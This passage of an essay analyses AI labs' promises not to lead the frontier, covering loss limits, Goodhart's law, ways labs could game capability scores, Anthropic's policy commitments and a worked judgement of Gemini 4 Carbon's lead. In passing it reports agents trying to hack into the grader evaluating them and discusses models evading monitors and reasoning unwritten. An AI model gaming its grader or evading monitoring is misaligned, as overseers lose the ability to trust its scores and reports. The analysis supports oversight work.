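Auditors could look for this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to see whether its loss drops quickly. But some cases would be unclear, such as when a lab had switched to predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a lab deliberately sabotages its result on a particular dataset.

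### Whether a limit would still help

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, consider a simple rule under which labs would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that the rule would be good, but less good than other ways to slow AI development.

Besides gaming, their main worry is what they call an overhang, in which labs would keep discovering better training methods but the limit would stop them from using those methods in new base models. If someone stole the methods, or the limit ended, progress could jump. They also think existing base models may be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter systems without crossing the limit.

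They support the rule anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives more time and labs could amend the standard as problems appeared. They would like it much more if it also restricted the buildup of unused methods. They aren't very concerned about the unknown floor or the lack of a link to practical tests, because these problems mainly affect when to apply a limit, and they believe AI development should slow down now. Someone who doesn't share that belief has more reason to worry about both problems.

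Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward smaller base models with much heavier RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase points. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger base models misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests. Stronger base models can also do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

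Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. California's and New York's AI laws are based on the amount of computation in a training run, but he thinks loss reflects capability much better. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than the $10^{26}$ operations at which those laws begin to apply.

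### Which measure to use

To compare two labs, a judge should use an index of finished models. On Anthropic's index, its own Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested Fable with its best internal settings and Astra with public ones, but testers can rerun both models with matching settings. A judge can't tell from the models' pretraining losses, 0.237 for Fable and 0.761 for Astra, which lab leads.

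Pretraining loss is better than the index for following one lab over time, as long as the lab keeps the same test text and counts tokens the same way. It is also available earlier, before RL has produced a finished model. If loss drops suddenly, the judge should ask for an index score as soon as that model is ready. A flat curve is not evidence that the lab has stopped advancing, since OpenAI advanced from GPT-4o to o3 with little change in loss.

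## What happens when a restraint promise depends on a score

A limit on pretraining loss gives a lab a reason to make its loss look worse, and any promise that depends on a score creates a similar incentive. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The ECI has tracked capability fairly well so far, but labs have had little reason to score badly on it.

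### Four versions of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In AI testing, it explains why the model in first place is usually a little worse than its score indicates. A promise not to lead reverses the effect. If a lab releases the lowest-scoring of ten equally good versions of a model, that version will on average be better than its score indicates.

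Judges can correct for this if they know how large the errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the real goal and $\xi$ is the error. If both vary normally and independently, and the errors average zero, a judge should shrink a score's distance from the average by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}$$

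With standard deviations of 3 points for capability and 2 for error, a score 6 points below average implies capability only about 4 points below average. This correction fails if huge errors are much more common than hugely capable models, because a higher score among the top scorers can then indicate lower capability. Leaked test questions could cause errors that large, and may have done so for the Baidu model that recited test questions.

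Extremal Goodhart happens when someone pushes a measure outside the range where it worked. One number describes most models fairly well because labs have tried to improve many abilities together. If a lab made a model superb at AI research but poor at everything else, the model might get a middling ECI score. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

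Causal Goodhart happens when a score rises with some feature that doesn't produce the ability being measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Long, heavily formatted answers probably raised the LMArena rating of Meta's experimental version of Llama 4. A lab that wanted to avoid first place could make its model terse, which might lower its rating without making it less able.

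Adversarial Goodhart happens when someone with different aims manipulates the measure on purpose. A lab can do this by choosing what to test and publish, and a model may do it too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it studied as too weak for such strategies but says later ones might manage them. Amodei recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the grader evaluating them.

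Better statistics can reduce the damage from honest error, but a lab that games a measure can respond to each correction by looking for another weakness. Gaming is therefore the main threat to a promise of restraint.

### Opposite incentives

A lab that competes for customers wants a capable model and high published scores. If it promises not to lead, it still wants a capable model, because customers pay for what the model can do, but it now wants low scores.

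A lab has limited room to evade its promise with a released model, because Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and customers will test the model whatever the lab publishes, and the lab's sales staff still want good numbers to show. Evasion could be easiest with an unreleased model, which outsiders usually can't test.

Restraint can also bring rewards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped in November when the company announced a delay to its next model. This is weak evidence that investors like restraint, since they may have expected the delay to cost little.

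A lab that stays behind may lose some influence over its rivals' safety practices, though Amodei concedes in a footnote to his November essay that it can still pull them toward better practice, only less powerfully. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) treats this as a reason not to race for first place, because racing for the lead pushes rivals to race on capability as well as safety.

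### Ways to keep a score down

The easiest way to keep a score under the limit is to test less thoroughly. A lab could give its model one attempt per question, few tokens or a mediocre scaffold, and report the results accurately. After release, independent testers would then get higher scores than the lab had published, the reverse of the usual pattern. No lab is known to have done this to stay under a limit, but Anthropic has undertested by mistake. Outsiders know this because Anthropic (2026) disclosed, in its record of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, that some of its tests under the 2023 policy left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

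A lab could instead concentrate its improvements on abilities the index omits, such as open-ended work without checkable answers. Customers would then report large gains that hardly moved the index. This would be difficult to do on a large scale, because abilities tend to rise together. There is no documented case, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests a related possibility, that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its internal index rise faster than Epoch's. This is only a conjecture, and it concerns a lab trying to do well, but hidden gains would produce the same pattern.

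A lab can release in small steps without deceiving anyone. Outsiders would see frequent releases, each scoring slightly above the old record. OpenAI's releases after o1 fit this pattern. A cumulative limit would cover it.

It is hard to condemn a lab for waiting until a rival releases first, since some people thought Anthropic had promised to do that. A lab that waited would release days or weeks after its rival, but releases often cluster anyway, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had waited. The closest known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude. Waiting restrains a lab very little if its rival is only days behind.

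A lab can also keep a promise about releases by withholding its stronger model from the public while its own researchers continue to use it. Labs do have stronger internal models, though not necessarily because of a promise. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with Mythos, and no other change of pace. Including the internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

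Outsiders learn about an internal model only when the lab chooses to describe it. Anthropic itself determines whether an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analyzed, and it has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that one could.

Outsiders can see some of the labs' lobbying over the rules, because labs publish policy proposals, but they don't hear the private conversations. Anthropic has publicly proposed that a law should cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. No lab is known to have pressed an index's operator to hold down the lab's score.

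A lab that writes its own promise can also revise it. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research to specify that it would not be met if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. This seems to make the threshold harder to meet. But Anthropic explained the change publicly, and four months later it decided it had met the threshold anyway.

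### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's policy once contained a simpler commitment. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It replaced this approach in February 2026, arguing that the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful developer paused alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose writer takes significant responsibility for the change, describes it as a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" and adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

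The version in force since July 2026 includes the commitment to delay while Anthropic has a significant lead. The commitment applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. One way to meet this threshold is with models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best earlier stretch of at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much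 of the doubling. If effective scale, which includes both computation and efficiency, grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows about 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

An index can measure this rate of progress, but the policy doesn't specify which index to use. It also gives no number for a "significant lead".

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is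 about where the company's research is heading.

If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model imminently, one of the two conditions for a delay is met. The other, clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, is much harder to meet. OpenAI's best public model was only 3 points behind Anthropic's on Anthropic's own index, so Anthropic could hardly have had such evidence. In a race this close, the commitment may never take effect. A lab that would rather not delay also has little reason to look hard for evidence about its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether the conditions are met and will have to use its best judgment.

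Under another commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can. Neither commitment requires a delay when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which may be the most dangerous case.

Other labs mostly promise to act at fixed levels of danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development or deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. These commitments apply regardless of which lab is ahead. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks do take rivals into account, but neither includes a promise to stay behind them. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might relax its safeguards if another developer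 released a comparably dangerous system without them. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### The 14-day wait

In November 2026 Amodei announced a restraint that doesn't depend on rivals. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses new frontier models to improve future AI, and the wait could grow over time. BNN Bloomberg's article of the same title (2026) describes the rule as covering Anthropic's "most advanced AI models". These descriptions could cover different models, since a new model slightly weaker than Anthropic's best might count as a frontier model without being among its most advanced. Neither description includes a score or a margin, so someone at Anthropic would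 have to decide which models qualify.

Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. In the 14-day wait, researchers would do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so the lab would lose 2.3 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the lab would lose 7 days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when AI is speeding up its research most, and nobody has to measure the speedup.

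The rule would also be fairly hard to evade by manipulating a score. But a lab could describe a new model as a minor update, use an early version before training ends, or start counting the 14 days before the model is ready. An outsider would need access to the lab's internal records to notice any of these.

Anthropic's other measures that month also relied on judgment. It delayed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These measures give Anthropic no reason to lower a score, but outsiders also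 have no number to check them against. The company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

### Making a promise harder to game

A promise that depends on several measures, such as the ECI, the Artificial Analysis index and METR's time horizon, needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each measure has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a lead. If a lead on any of the three breaks the promise, a judge will accuse an innocent lab about 14% of the time. If the lab must lead on all three to break it, the lab can escape by lowering whichever score is easiest to lower. Requiring a lead on two of the three is a sensible compromise, because it cuts false accusations to under 1% and forces a dishonest lab to lower at least two scores. That rate would probably be higher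 in practice, because the measures share some data and their errors aren't independent.

Hidden tests prevent a lab from training its model to do well or badly on particular questions. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever wrote them. A lab can also lower its model's score without seeing the questions, by limiting how many tokens the model uses.

Evaluators inside the lab could look for stronger internal models, better settings and unpublished scores. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes that each frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the lab kept its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September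 2026, without waiting for other labs, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that outsiders with good access can be candid. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

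The main objection is that the public may see only the evaluators' conclusions, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on the speedup. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended on them, but readers still had to trust METR's judgment. Evaluators who need a lab's cooperation also have a reason not to offend it. Anthropic excludes organizations with a financial interest in the company from formally reviewing its risk reports, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the reviewers.

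A margin below the frontier protects against honest errors but does little to stop a lab from deliberately lowering its score, since a lab that can lower it by 3 points may be able to lower it by 6.

A panel of experts could judge from all the evidence whether the lab had kept to the spirit of its promise. But experts can disagree even about a written definition. In early November, for example, Anthropic was telling investors that it might be about to meet its threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. A lab that chose the panel's members could also influence the verdict.

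### A public number or someone's judgment

The best argument for a public number is that people outside the lab can check it. Everyone can argue about an index's flaws before a promise depends on it, and the lab can't reinterpret the result afterward. Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to check judgment. In February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to Brinsa, the company was firmer about the speedup from AI publicly in its August risk report than it was privately, where it considered a factor above 2 plausible. A published index with a fixed formula would have given everyone the same estimate.

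The number might still not have settled the question, because METR's interval for the speedup on the AECI includes values above and below the threshold.

An index can also lag behind progress, since it measures models that already exist and the research behind them is older still. Zinner notes that Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, then added a week later that this had already happened. By relying on forecasts, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without waiting for its current models to show it. Tests chosen in advance become outdated, and Anthropic stopped relying on them in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. If a number is the only test, a lab can technically keep its promise by lowering its score.

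A promise can use both a score and judgment if judgment can only make the rule stricter. The lab would have to act whenever its public score crossed a threshold fixed in advance, even if it disputed the result. An outside panel could also require action when it had good evidence that the score was too low, but it couldn't exempt the lab when the score showed a lead. This would sometimes delay a lab that wasn't ahead, and a commercial lab might refuse those terms. The lab could make false alarms rarer by paying for more precise tests before making the promise.

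## One recent release judged from start to finish

On October 28, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which immediately took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Google DeepMind has not promised to stay behind its rivals, but suppose it had promised not to advance the frontier, and someone had to judge whether Carbon broke that promise.

### The scores

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon 59 points, nine more than Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous flagship. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57 as the closest rivals.

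The nine-point gain is the more impressive number, but it compares Google with itself. Argon was eight points behind Opus, so the first eight points only brought Google level. The estimated increment to the frontier is

$$\Delta = 59 - 58 = 1$$

The table sets out the evidence from launch day and marks as missing what a judge would still need.

| Measure | Carbon | Best rival | Carbon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
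| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5 | 59 | 58 (Opus 5.5) | +1 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 59 | 62 (Opus 5.5) | −3 |
| ECI | missing | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | unknown |
| METR's time horizon | missing | missing | unknown |
| Google's own tests | first on most | missing | unknown |

No ECI score or time horizon for Carbon appears to have been available that day. METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. Carbon would have needed an ECI above 169 to set a record, and about 172.5 to lead by three months. A score of 170 or 171 might not have settled the matter, because ECI scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, a score of 154.0 with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

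Franzen reports that Carbon came first on most common enterprise benchmarks in Google's tests. This doesn't establish how large the leads were or whether the settings matched. Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), also calls the model state of the art in cybersecurity. ExploitBench could not show this, because GPT-6 Astra already had a perfect score on it. Build Fast with AI, a website that compares models, lists OpenAI's figures for Astra on two tests where Carbon could score higher, 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Higher scores for Carbon on those tests, under matching settings, would support Google's claim.

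### With and without limited releases

At first Google gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Carbon led all the models scored on the index by one point, but Opus 5.5 was still ahead among models the public could use.

Google opened Carbon to everyone on November 10, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), published on November 18, ranks Google's next model, Neon, third with 61 points, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and one point ahead of Carbon. Carbon was therefore already behind Fable 5.2 when the public got access, and it never led the public frontier on this index. If Google had released it to everyone on October 28, it would have led for 12 days.

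Judging a promise about building models requires a comparison that includes the labs' unreleased models. Those models have no scores on this index, so Carbon's first place shows only that it led the models Artificial Analysis had tested.

### Whether the measures agree

The two Artificial Analysis indices have different leaders. On the Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding products, Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code beat Carbon in Google's Antigravity. A judge worried about AI that writes software would therefore have ranked Carbon second.

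Carbon came first on four of the main index's nine tests, and those four carry 45% of the weight. It did less well on the long office projects of AA-Briefcase, where it scored 1609, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1678 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had led the day before with 1812.

The overall lead depends on one small part of the index. Artificial Analysis gives 5% of the weight to not making up answers on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. When Carbon didn't know the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 11% of the time and otherwise held back. Opus gave a wrong one 50% of the time. This difference is worth

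$$0.05 \times (89 - 50) = 1.95$$

points to Carbon, about twice its lead. Without this component, Opus would be ahead by about a point, and rounding could make the two level at best. Opus may even know more of the answers. If the test's combined score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which fits the figures for both Google models, Opus answered about 65% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%.

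Carbon's caution helps people look up facts, but people who ask for restraint usually worry about other things, so the judge should decide beforehand whether to count this caution.

The index had also just changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on October 27, one day before Carbon's launch, replacing or upgrading five of the nine tests. In late September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's Argon level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points, but on version 5 Argon trailed 57 to 50. If the change lowered Carbon's score relative to Astra's by as much as it lowered Argon's, Carbon's two-point lead over Astra would have been about nine points on the old version. This is only a guess, since Carbon may be better suited to the new tests than Argon is. A judge who had chosen the benchmarks before Google trained Carbon would need its score on the old version, which is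 missing.

### Whether the lead exceeds the error

Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, so the gap between 59 and 58 could be from almost zero to almost two points. The launch post gives no error range, but a judge can estimate one from the task counts in Artificial Analysis's methodology. Coding and science make up half the index, but their four tests contain only 308 tasks in total, and the physics test has 40.

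If each task is either right or wrong and repeated attempts at the same task add no information, each model's total has a standard error of about 1.5 points, ignoring any error in the AA-Briefcase ratings. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the lead is about 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +3.3. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 308 tasks three or five times, which narrows the interval. But even if every repeat were worth as much as a new task, the interval would run from about −0.3 to +2.3.

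On the wider of these estimates, the probability that Carbon was really ahead of Opus on the kind of work the index covers is about 80%. That is decent evidence but not proof, and the interval is too wide to show that the two models are within two or three points of each other. Artificial Analysis could settle this by comparing the models task by task and publishing the standard error of the difference. A one-point lead would be clear only if that error were below about 0.5.

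Grading adds another source of error. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading in August, the largest increase in any model's score was 2.7 points.

The nine-point gain over Argon, however, is almost eight times the estimated standard error, so Google had certainly improved on its own model.

### Ceilings and settings

Saturation doesn't affect this verdict, because the highest score on any of the nine tests before Carbon's launch was 78%, so a better model could still score higher. Some other tests no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. ARC Prize lists Argon, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 and the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash all at 98.5% on one of its puzzle sets, although Argon beat Flash by 12 points on the old version of the Artificial Analysis index.

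Artificial Analysis kept the physics test difficult by removing 30 questions that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. This may slightly favor a new model, because the older models missed some of the remaining questions through bad luck.

Selective reporting is less of a worry than with a launch table because Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself. Artificial Analysis also says that 60% of the index now uses private questions or answers, which makes leaks less likely.

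The effort settings look fair too. Artificial Analysis tested Carbon at high effort and the two rivals at their maximum. Opus scores 58 at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, so testing it at low effort could have given Carbon a lead of more than 20 points. Longer output doesn't explain Carbon's lead either, since it used about 123,000 output tokens per task, compared with 173,000 for Opus.

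GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 57 may be slightly too low. It was measured at maximum effort, but the model's best result on the physics test, 72%, came at high effort. Using each model's best setting on each test, as Epoch does, could narrow Carbon's two-point lead over Astra. Settling this would require all three models' scores on all nine tests at every setting.

Google also planned to adjust Carbon's safeguards before the general release, so the public version may differ from the one Artificial Analysis tested in October. The November post puts Carbon at about 60, or at an unchanged 59 if Artificial Analysis calculated the one-point gap to Neon before rounding, so there is no sign that the score fell.

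### What later tests add

Neon's scores give a rough idea of how much Carbon might gain from more effort. Neon matches Carbon when both run at high effort, and scores one point higher at a setting called xhigh. If Carbon could use that setting and gained as much, its lead over Opus would double, provided nobody found a similar improvement for Opus. But more effort doesn't always help. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh.

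The Coding Agent Index shows why scores from different dates can't be compared directly. By November 18, Carbon's score had fallen from 59 to 55 and Opus's from 62 to 58. Models from two companies are unlikely to have become four points worse at the same time, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed the test. Opus still led Carbon by three points. Neon scored 59, a gain of at least three points over Carbon on the November scale, though it only matches Carbon's October score.

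Nobody appears to have published a proper rerun of Carbon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with newer scaffolds, and these figures don't replace one. With the wider error estimate, Carbon would have to gain about 1.3 points more than Opus for its lead to become clear. If Opus gained one point more than Carbon, the lead would disappear.

### The lead in months

Version 5 was a day old, so it had no yearly slope with which to convert the lead to months. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside it to track capability over time on one scale. This step would depend on Carbon's lead and the frontier's slope on that index.

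We can still set some limits without it. One point equals at least three months of progress only if the frontier rises by four points a year or less. At four points a year, the frontier would need about six months to go from Carbon's 59 to Neon's 61, but two other models had passed Neon's score within three weeks. Three weeks is too short to establish a trend, but a pace that slow is hard to believe, so Carbon's lead was probably equal to much less than three months. But if the true lead was 3.3 points, the top of the wider interval, it would equal three months at a pace of 13 points a year, which is quite possible.

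Carbon's lead lasted 12 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2. If Anthropic would have released Fable 5.2 on the same day anyway, the frontier on this index reached Carbon's level at most 12 days sooner than it would have without Carbon. The short duration doesn't mean the lead was small, because a rival that makes a large jump can quickly overtake even a large lead.

### The verdict under three standards

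| Standard | What counts as an advance | Verdict on Carbon | Step that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Any record, including by a model with limited access | It advanced the frontier | Comparison set |
| Middle | A record larger than the error | Neither an advance nor parity is shown | Error |
| Lenient | A lead of at least three months | No advance is shown | Size in months |

The strict verdict is the easiest to overturn. Counting only public models would change it to no advance, and so would leaving out the credit for not making up answers. The verdict also applies only to the main index, since Carbon never led on coding agents.

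Under the middle standard, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If Google had promised to lead by no more than two points, it couldn't show that it had kept the promise, because the interval reaches +3.3, but a critic couldn't show that Google had broken it either. I would rather say that Carbon probably set a small record than give a yes or no.

 The lenient verdict is the most secure of the three, though a slope from the Progress Index could still change it.

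Neon is easier to judge because Google made it public at launch and it was behind two public rivals on the main index, so it didn't advance that frontier under any of the three standards. Google's best score rose from 50 with Argon to 61 with Neon in seven weeks, but only about one of those 11 points went beyond what a rival had already reached. Neon may still put more pressure on other labs than Carbon did, because it roughly matches Fable 5.2 on the Coding Agent Index and costs $6.86 per task instead of $15.47.
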